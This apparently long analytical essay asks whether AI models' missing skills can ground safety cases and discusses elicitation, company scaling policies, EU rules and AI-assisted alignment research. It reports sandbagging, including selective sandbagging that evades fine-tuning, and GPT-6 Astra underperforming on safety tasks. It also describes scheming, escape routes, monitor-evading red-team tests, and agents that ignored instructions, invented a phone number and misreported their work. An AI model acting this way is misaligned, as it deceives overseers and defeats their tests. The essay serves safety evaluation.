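Laboratory work also requires deciding what to do next. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked five agents what experiment should follow. The best agent met 40.8% of the criteria, which were drawn from the laboratories' own decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. However, writing the right hint requires the judgement that the agents lack, so hints don't help a novice working alone.

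### Research without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Ordinary benchmarks measure open-ended performance poorly. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that developers can train a model for any task precise enough to score automatically, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. A low score can also mislead, since an agent may fail only because a website asked it to prove that it was human. The paper recommends "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent a few long, realistic tasks, read the records closely and help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested.

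Several of the same researchers tried this on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

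The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the first results were poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of rethinking the experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, nearly all the same failures appeared.

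Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But larger tests point the same way. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, pursuing research directions proposed by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted the agent's own records.

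A numerical score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. A program could measure how well each method worked, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars of computing. Each measurement required a training run, and a low score gave the agents little idea what to try next.

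The evidence that the chasm is *growing* is weaker. Progress on verifiable tasks has been fast, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have only a first round of results on open-ended research, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models and scaffolds. Less demanding open-ended work has improved. When a researcher at Epoch AI, a research group, first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models a broader set of the group's work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, including graphic design and planning research, and the best two averaged 65%. We can't calculate a rate of progress from these two results because the tasks and marking differed, but they don't suggest that open-ended ability has stopped improving.

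### Long projects

Bengio and colleagues thought that the AI systems of the time couldn't escape human control, partly because agents tended to lose track of long tasks. That weakness has since shrunk, at least in programming. A survey of open-world evaluations by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents stay coherent over long coding tasks if they have a good scaffold. In one project, which cost about $20,000, agents spent weeks building a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

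In their own test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention after forgetting where it had stored some login details. Of the $1,000 spent, $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms.

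The six-day research projects had similar results. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, but they gradually stopped following their instructions. They ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews, and both papers exceeded a nine-page limit. Agents are not fully reliable on shorter work either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

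Length alone is therefore a poor basis for a weakest-link argument. The argument is stronger for long work on a visual interface, because the tasks agents can manage there are 10 to 100 times shorter than in text, though even that limit may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure.

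### What makes a weakness last

Five features could plausibly make a weakness last. There may be no substitute for the skill outside the model, checking success may take substantial resources, practice may require physical materials or time, the work may need the skill at every step, or the data needed to teach it may be private. Weaknesses that have already been fixed show how much each feature hinders repair.

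A weakness is quickest to repair when a substitute for the missing skill already exists. In 2025, Incalmo used ordinary code to supply the detailed commands that leading models were still getting wrong. No program could do the bench work for the novices in the laboratory trial, but a trained technician could, so the lack of hands-on skill protects only against people who can't get such help.

Weaknesses also tend to disappear quickly when results are easy to check. In June 2026, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators to predict what would happen in the research projects, and nine of the 11 who answered expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. It didn't, presumably because a stronger model could use each error message to correct its next attempt. Success is also easy to check in the strategy game Slay the Spire, where a player clearly wins or loses.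 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. By contrast, Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that tests in biology are slow and costly and give only part of the answer, whereas a computer can check many mathematical results almost for free.

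The need for physical practice gives less protection than experts expected. In the trial Hong and colleagues planned in 2025, more than half of the group without AI succeeded in growing cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard for novices, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. That group had unlimited attempts, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos and practice probably made up for the missing mentor. This repair still required weeks of work in a stocked laboratory, which leaves a much larger safety margin than a repair that only requires buying a calculator.

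A tool can't easily replace a skill that a model needs at every step, but a better model can remove the weakness. Poor vision held back the models that played Pokémon in 2025, even when they had navigation tools. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 didn't need those tools.

Lack of access to private data prevents a repair only until someone can produce a substitute. A shortage of examples limited OpenAI's cybersecurity fine-tune in 2025, but by 2026 *Feyospace-v1* had enough recorded runs to reach a leading level in that field. A model can even produce such records itself if a program can check the outcome, as Wei and colleagues' agent did. Private laboratory notebooks are harder to replace because a model can't generate true experimental results by itself.

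None of the five features is enough alone to make a weakness last. A weakness is probably most durable when checking takes a lot of resources and practice is physical and slow, because each attempt takes days and may not reveal what went wrong. Without quick, informative feedback, retries, voting and reinforcement learning lose most of their effectiveness. Poor judgement in AI research is less likely to last, since the experiments run on computers and a good automatic reviewer would make checking quick and easy. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training with such a reviewer could bring quick progress. They can't tell whether today's AI reviewers are good enough, because both of the agents' papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

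### Whether anyone has really tried

A weakness may also have lasted only because few people have tried to repair it, and this is largely true of the laboratory trial. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and ordinary access to chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not an estimate of what additional scaffolds and tools could do. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more of the same help would probably not have been enough.

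The research agents had more support, including sub-agents, outside reviewers and an extra day. Kirgis and colleagues also tried to stop the agent from giving up too early by barring it from starting to write for 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged that it had explored enough. This failed, but the sub-agent could lift the rule, which was an obvious loophole. An outside expert quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a news report from *Nature*, thought that a scaffold with tighter constraints could fix some of the failures. Such a scaffold might make an agent use its time and budget, but it wouldn't necessarily help the agent choose a better experiment.

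More people are now working on these weaknesses. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones. Developers can train for a skill once they can score it, so a new benchmark for a neglected weakness may be an early sign that the weakness won't last.

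### A fair attempt

A fair attempt at repair would target the failures that researchers have already identified. In a laboratory trial, one group of novices could have only the internet, a second could also have a current model, and a third could have that model with tools designed to catch the mistakes found in the 2025 transcripts. The tasks would have to use harmless materials. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 320 people, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

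A cheaper design would compare models directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Running the laboratory tasks the same way, with an old and a new model, would show how quickly the weakness is shrinking.

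For open-ended research, several teams could compete to build the best scaffold or fine-tune, then run it on unpublished questions the teams hadn't seen. Graders should receive the agents' papers mixed with human ones, without labels, to reduce bias and test whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues also recommend stating in advance what the test measures, holding trial runs, and publishing the costs, the logs and every human intervention. If the best team still failed, its budget would be a rough lower bound on the safety margin for anyone with similar skills and the same model.

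## What safety cases and rules can claim from a missing skill

If a good team spends a large budget trying to repair a model's missing skill and fails, the failure is useful evidence for a company deciding whether to release the model and for a regulator checking that decision. In nuclear energy, aviation and the railways, companies organise safety evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Designs in those industries are usually fixed, so the argument largely holds until the design changes.

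Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and that its risks change with fine-tuning, scaffolding and the way people use it. A safety case that relies on a missing skill can therefore become false even if the model stays the same. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model also may not control when that model changes.

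### A template for claiming inability

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the skills for serious cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, which claims that a system can't do the harm even without safeguards. They chose it because it is the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers mostly relied on it at the time. A developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model could do it but reliably wouldn't.

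The template breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until a test or document can support each of them. In simplified form, the chain for one kind of attack is:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses none through known kinds of attack, and the developer will notice and respond to new kinds.
3. It can't make a person without technical skills as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
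4. It can't raise such a person's results on a set of security puzzles to an apprentice's level.
5. It stayed below that level in every test set-up that matters, such as an agent working with some human supervision.
6. The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as the people in claim 3 could.

Claim 3 is one of several that a developer would need, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. To support claim 4, the developer has to find out how well non-experts and apprentices do on the puzzles using only internet search. New kinds of attack can't be tested in advance, so the second half of claim 2 rests on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

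Claims 4 and 5 serve the same purpose as premise 2 in the weakest-link argument, and claim 6 serves the same purpose as premise 3. Stating claim 6 explicitly is an improvement, because people arguing informally often infer safety directly from a low score.

### How poor elicitation defeats the argument

For each part of the template, Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Most of the defeaters for claim 6 concern ordinary under-elicitation, where the testers didn't try hard enough. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, testers should add tools and scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and keep improving them on practice tasks until the gains start to diminish. They should also watch public leaderboards for new techniques and have outsiders review their records.

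Even then, some people will keep their improvements secret, and a state may have a private database of software flaws that is better training material than the testers had. The template addresses both problems by setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a model that improves after the test still can't do serious harm. But it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Incalmo shows how large the margin may need to be. In a plain loop, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 simulated networks. A developer who saw that score and set the danger threshold at 20 would have looked very cautious, yet the same model succeeded in 37 with Incalmo. The original score would have been accurate, and only claim 6 would have been wrong. The rule about diminishing gains might not have helped either, because gains from better prompts could have levelled off long before anyone thought of writing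 8,000 lines of code.

Claim 6 also fails if the model is sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this and suggested fine-tuning as a safeguard. Both points are weaker now, given the reports about GPT-6 Astra and the experimental models that resist fine-tuning.

The template treats every claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities. The product rule would then apply to the safety case itself. If five supporting claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. If one were false, the model could still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

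The same weakness affects safety cases outside cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, rested on the claim that the model lacked the skills scheming requires. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) list the addition of scaffolds, tools and memory as an open challenge to this kind of claim.

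### A test team that stands in for the attacker

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research offers a method, human-bounding elicitation, for judging whether testers have done enough. The developer hires a team to act as the people it is worried about. If the team is at least as capable as those people and still can't get the model to do the harm, those people presumably can't either. For example, 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and each contractor would probably be more skilled.

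This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's view that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do when people are free to add anything to it. Redwood Research's claim covers only what particular people can do with the model while it and its surroundings stay the same. If the attackers are no better than the team, the team's best result is an upper bound on what they can achieve. The evidence that they are no better concerns how many people there are, what they know, and how much time and money they have.

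In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aims to test models with the kinds of scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to use in real systems. This standard of elicitation is sensible for ordinary users, but an attacker who builds something unusual could draw out more capability than the tests did.

Redwood Research points out that scaffolds or training methods might improve radically after a test, and a developer can't hire a substitute for the whole research community. The 100 contractors might beat any lone attacker on the day of the test, but a year later the attacker could download a scaffold that took a university group months to write. The contractors could download it too and still match the attacker, but only if they test the model again.

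Redwood Research suggests that developers either forecast such improvements or monitor them. Forecasting has a poor record. Pimpale and colleagues, for instance, underestimated how well newer models would do with a simple scaffold. Monitoring means repeating the tests as techniques improve and treating each result as valid only until the next one.

Comparing people doesn't work if the worry is what the model might do by itself. Redwood Research mentions a test of AI research skills in which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training such an agent to imitate human examples could make it perform worse, so testers would underestimate its ability. A model could also sandbag selectively. If testers split ten dangerous tasks into five for fine-tuning and five for the final test, the model might hold back on only one of the test tasks, and the training would never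 correct it.

### Open and closed weights

Repeated testing protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can restrict a tool, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Attackers can then use a new repair for at most roughly the time between tests plus the time the company takes to respond. If it tests every six months and takes a month to respond, attackers could use a scaffold published the day after a test for almost seven months.

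Open-weight models have no such limit. The developer can repeat the tests and learn that the model has become dangerous, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight. It has to cover repairs that people will invent for as long as anybody has a reason to use the model.

That period largely ends once attackers can freely get a better model. OpenAI relied partly on similar reasoning when it compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models. However, that reasoning concerns how much harm one more model adds, which could be very little even if the model is quite capable of causing harm.

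Closed weights don't guarantee that a developer can or will withdraw a model either. Redwood Research's method assumes that the software stays secure, and a thief who copies the parameters is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, as Goemans and colleagues note. The ability to withdraw a model doesn't help if the company keeps selling it after finding a problem.

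### What companies require of themselves

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to create a sixfold buffer, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It dropped both figures in October 2024. Instead, testers had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further research and larger models would change the results.

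Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer to leave. In its review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

The experiments on repairs suggest the 1% was fairly generous and the buffer was small. Many of the repairs that Davidson and colleagues reviewed took less than 1% of the training compute, and a single good one could have used up a sixfold buffer. Their estimates are rough but support Anthropic's doubts about setting a number.

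By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, but it gave no number for that distance. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, doesn't set an amount of elicitation or a numerical buffer. The table compares it with published frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

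| | Elicitation | Buffer | When the company tests or reports again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed standard | No number | Every three to six months, and for models that are significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best available scaffolds, versions that rarely refuse, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | No number, but OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound | For new leading models, and for major changes such as new features or releasing the weights |
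| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to use | A warning level below the dangerous one | Regularly, and more often if progress speeds up |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to Redwood Research's method because it adjusts the amount of elicitation to the attacker and the access the attacker will have. The fine-tuning of gpt-oss was an example. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

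Anthropic's old policy required the company to reassess a model after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, a trigger meant for repairs, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). The current version requires extra reports between the regular ones for new models or models that Anthropic finds to be riskier, so a powerful new scaffold for an old model apparently wouldn't require one by itself. The next regular report should still cover it, because these reports include every publicly available model.

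The consequences of a test result have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors won't.

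These frameworks depend less and less on missing skills. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI could therefore no longer make an inability argument for Astra, and would have had to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues expect the same to happen with the most capable systems in general.

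Missing skills can still be one part of a larger argument. Anthropic recommends that a safety case about sabotage by AI systems rely heavily on the limits of their abilities only while the risk is barely plausible. As the risk grows, the case should add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the systems' behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these might be stronger than the company believes. The report makes seven other claims, so its argument doesn't depend on the first alone.

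### What the European Union requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

Developers who sign must test these models with state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. The elicitation must match both what realistic attackers could do and how the developers expect people to use the model. If customers will get a model with a web browser and a code interpreter, testing the bare model isn't enough.

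The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. Developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and update their report if the model's abilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools or more computing power per task. As written, these requirements address premise 3 more thoroughly than the company frameworks do. But the Code doesn't specify how much a developer must spend on elicitation, and "state of the art" could mean very different things for a skill that thousands of people are trying to improve and for one that nobody has worked on.

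### A third of the original compute

Under separate European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than about a third as much computing power as the original training.

The repairs measured in experiments are far smaller than this. For the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, a third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as much as the longest fine-tune. For the largest protein models, a third would be 75 times as much as the longest repair. Scaffolds, tools and retrieval need no training, so someone could add any number of them without getting closer to the threshold.

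The threshold makes more sense as a way to divide paperwork between the companies that build models and those that modify them. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its old letters shouldn't have to produce the same documents as the company that built it. A threshold low enough to catch a $50 repair would apply to a vast number of harmless projects and still miss every scaffold, and criminals would be unlikely to register as providers anyway.

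The gap matters more for honest organisations that publish modified models. A research group could restore a missing skill to an open model and release the result without becoming its provider. If the original developer has signed the Code, it should have tested similar repairs, but it can't have tested those invented later. The size of the training run is therefore no reason to assume that a modified model still lacks the skills that the original lacked. A rule meant to catch repairs would have to depend on what the modified model can do. It could, for example, require a short test from anyone who publishes a model fine-tuned on a listed subject, such as virology, and exempt everyone else.

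### A claim with a budget and an expiry date

A version of the weakest-link claim that the evidence could support might read like this, with invented numbers:

> In tests that ended on 1 December 2026, version 2 of the model failed at step C in all of 6,000 attempts, using the best repairs the test team could find. Six engineers had spent eight weeks and $500,000 on scaffolds, public tools, retrieval and fine-tuning, separately and in combination. The company doesn't release the model's parameters or offer fine-tuning. It therefore expects that, until 1 March 2027, individuals and small groups with less skill and money than the team won't be able to complete the project with this model in up to 100 attempts. The claim lapses earlier if the company changes the model or its tools, if the parameters leak, or if anyone publishes a tool or scaffold that can do step C.

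A reader can check the list of repairs for any that nobody has tried, then ask for a test of the missing repair or run one. The words "in combination" matter because a repair may look useless until a second one is in place.

A test has to include many more attempts than an attacker could make. If a model fails all 100 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be under about 0.05%, and showing this takes nearly 6,000 failures in a row. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

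Nobody could run so many attempts at a task that takes days or costs thousands of dollars. The developer would need other evidence, such as records showing that the model never came close, or a limit on the attacker's attempts, like an account that locks after a few failures.

Naming the actors makes it clear who is left out. This claim doesn't cover a state with its own specialists and private data, an employee who can access the model's parameters, or the model acting on its own. Each of those needs a separate argument, probably based on security or monitoring.

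How long the claim should stay valid is partly guesswork, because few researchers have measured how much a fixed model improves after its release. Three months is at the cautious end of current practice. It matches the shortest interval between Anthropic's reports, and Barrett and colleagues use it in a trial safety case for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. In their example, if the company moves to a newer version of the model, it must also recheck the case before the agent can resume work.

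Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply such conditions with their models, as manufacturers of safety-critical parts do, so that customers know what they must not change. A hospital that adds a search tool to a model would then know that the developer's claim no longer applies to its system.

For an open-weight model, the developer would have to remove the sentence about keeping the parameters and count everyone who can download the model among the actors. An expiry date would not protect anyone, because copies would still be in use after it passed. The developer would also need either a budget that covers years of other people's improvements or an argument that equally capable models are already available.

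## What this means for using AI in alignment research

Developers also rely on a model lacking certain skills when they decide how to use it inside the company, for example in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A model good enough to speed up that research may still lack a skill it would need to cause a catastrophe. As long as it lacks that skill, people could perhaps get a lot of useful work from it at manageable risk.

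### The argument for a useful period

Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, calls this period a "sweet spot" and sets two conditions for it. The leading models must be able to greatly improve people's ability to handle the risks of AI, provided people can draw out the models' abilities. The models must also be unable to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. OpenAI's former superalignment team similarly planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power.

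Carlsmith argues that AI is likely to speed up work on making models more capable whether or not it helps with safety. If alignment research still moves at a human pace, models will probably soon become too capable to control, unless people hold back development for a long time. Carlsmith also suggests that a pause may be worth more during the period when AI can help people use the time than before it. But Carlsmith concedes that people have good reason to doubt anyone who rushes development until AI is close to dangerous and promises to slow down then.

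Some critics reject the whole approach. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say it has "an ordering error", because researchers would need to solve alignment before they could safely use AI to work on it. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, thought people should first find ways to make humans smarter. Carlsmith replies that the existing objections are too weak to justify giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone has made a very serious attempt to use it. Carlsmith grants, though, that the period may never come, that it may pass too quickly to matter, or that people may fail to get useful work out of the models while it lasts.

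### Which skill is missing

Carlsmith's diagrams put capability on a single scale, which Carlsmith acknowledges is a simplification. On that scale, the useful period exists if doing the research takes less capability than causing a catastrophe. If capability is instead several separate skills, whether the period exists depends on which skill the model lacks.

Suppose alignment research needs skills A, B and C, while a harmful project needs A, B and D. Under the product rule, the chances of success are as follows.

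| Missing skill | A | B | C | D | Research succeeds | Harm succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, which both need | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7% | 7% |
| D, which only harm needs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 58% | 7% |
| C, which only research needs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7% | 58% |
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% | 58% |

Repairing the missing skill always leads to the last row, but the repair adds something different each time. If B is missing, the model is neither very useful nor very dangerous, and one repair makes it both. If D is missing, research already goes well and the repair adds only danger. If C is missing, the model becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, and the repair helps only research.

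AI can therefore help with alignment research before it can cause a catastrophe only if it is weak at a skill that causing a catastrophe requires and the research doesn't. Showing that the model is weak at something important isn't enough.

### Where real skills fall

Many of the skills researchers most want to improve are like B. An agent that spends a week studying how a model represents false statements has to plan its experiments, remember which ones failed and keep working when a program crashes. An AI system trying to escape human control would need the same abilities. Programming and tool use are also useful to both.

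Good examples of D are harder to find. Most alignment research needs neither laboratory skill nor a way past the identity checks for renting cloud computers, but a willing person could supply either. Some alignment researchers have a reason to improve a model's ability to act undetected under supervision, which would otherwise be a better example. Redwood Research describes experiments in which a red team prompts a model to hide flaws in a company's code despite monitoring, so that researchers can estimate how much damage a hostile model could do.

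Restricted access may be a better barrier than any of these. Carlsmith's definition counts precautions as well as skills, so the period could exist even if the model lacks none of the skills. A model that can't send anything out of a sealed computer can't rent a server, however well it plans. But this argument depends on the computer staying sealed, so a developer making it needs evidence about security and monitoring instead of test scores showing what the model can't do.

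Models are still poor at some of the skills that only research needs, which is a problem for the hope. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended AI research produced only papers that deserved rejection, yet Mythos Preview could already complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A simulated attack is far from a catastrophe, but for research without human direction, these results look more like the third row of the table than the second.

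### Letting people supply the missing skill

The prospects for using AI in alignment research are better if people do the parts that the model does badly. Carlsmith lists ways AI already helps, such as grading a model's answers during training, labelling parts of a neural network and finding records in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. None of these tasks requires the model to run a project. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay favours AI advisers because the people they advise can compensate for the system's weaknesses.

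Having a person do the planning can break the symmetry in the first row. B rises to perhaps 0.8 for the research, which then succeeds 58% of the time, while a harmful project that the AI system pursues by itself stays at 7%. This does not protect against human misuse, because a criminal can also do the planning. It also limits how much faster the research can go, because a person still has to plan it.

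Researchers can also try again after a failure, whereas a harmful project may end when somebody notices the first attempt. If each attempt succeeds 7% of the time, ten independent attempts have just over a 50% chance of producing at least one success. But a success can be hard to recognise. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects AI to produce theories of how artificial minds work but doesn't know whether people could spot a subtly wrong one. A model may also make such mistakes deliberately. Kovacs reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, which suggests that researchers can't assume they are getting a model's best work.

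### Why developers repair the shared skills

A developer could try to preserve the first row by leaving B unrepaired. But it would then be selling agents that lose track of long jobs while competitors' agents don't, and its own research, including alignment research, would slow. The company that makes a repair gets most of the benefits, while a catastrophe would harm everybody.

Developers are therefore likely to repair planning, memory and long autonomous work long before any attacker has to. Redwood Research points out that if a model hid its general research ability, a large number of engineers would be trying to make it better at research. Those engineers will also be working on weaknesses the model isn't faking. A weakest-link argument based on a shared skill thus depends on the model staying weak at something many well-funded people are paid to improve.

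AI now helps make these repairs. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems, so it doesn't imply that the systems work alone.

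### Google's human bottleneck

A month earlier, Google had sounded more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, but that humans remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

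The 88% is good evidence that Google's engineers hadn't handed over the whole job, but it doesn't show how much of it they had handed over. A person could have steered a change by correcting one sentence of the instructions or by rewriting half the program. If AI cuts a person's share of each change from ten hours to two, that person can handle five times as many changes, even though each one still needs a human.

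In May, METR (2026) made a related objection to Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. A remaining human bottleneck is therefore weak evidence about speed. It is somewhat better evidence about control, because people who take part in most changes have a chance to notice something wrong. But we can infer little about D from it, since a model that needs help with Google's code may need none with a simpler harmful project.

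The October finding and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true, because AI may help a great deal with some stages of development while others, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limit the overall pace. Google's finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment and the remark came from an interview, but the pace may have changed since October.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

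METR reached a different result at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 people there and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

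Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a doubling would imply for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the training methods use it.
2. If AI doubles overall progress only by improving the methods, the methods must improve about two to three times as fast as before.
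3. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the figure in step 2.
4. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace may now take about a tenfold increase.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold increase, which fits well, though people can misjudge their own productivity. Measures of output can also mislead. In July, METR (2026) published an analysis by Thomas Kwa, who concluded from Anthropic's code output that AI had plausibly more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa warned that the new code might be wordier or much less valuable than the old.

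Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

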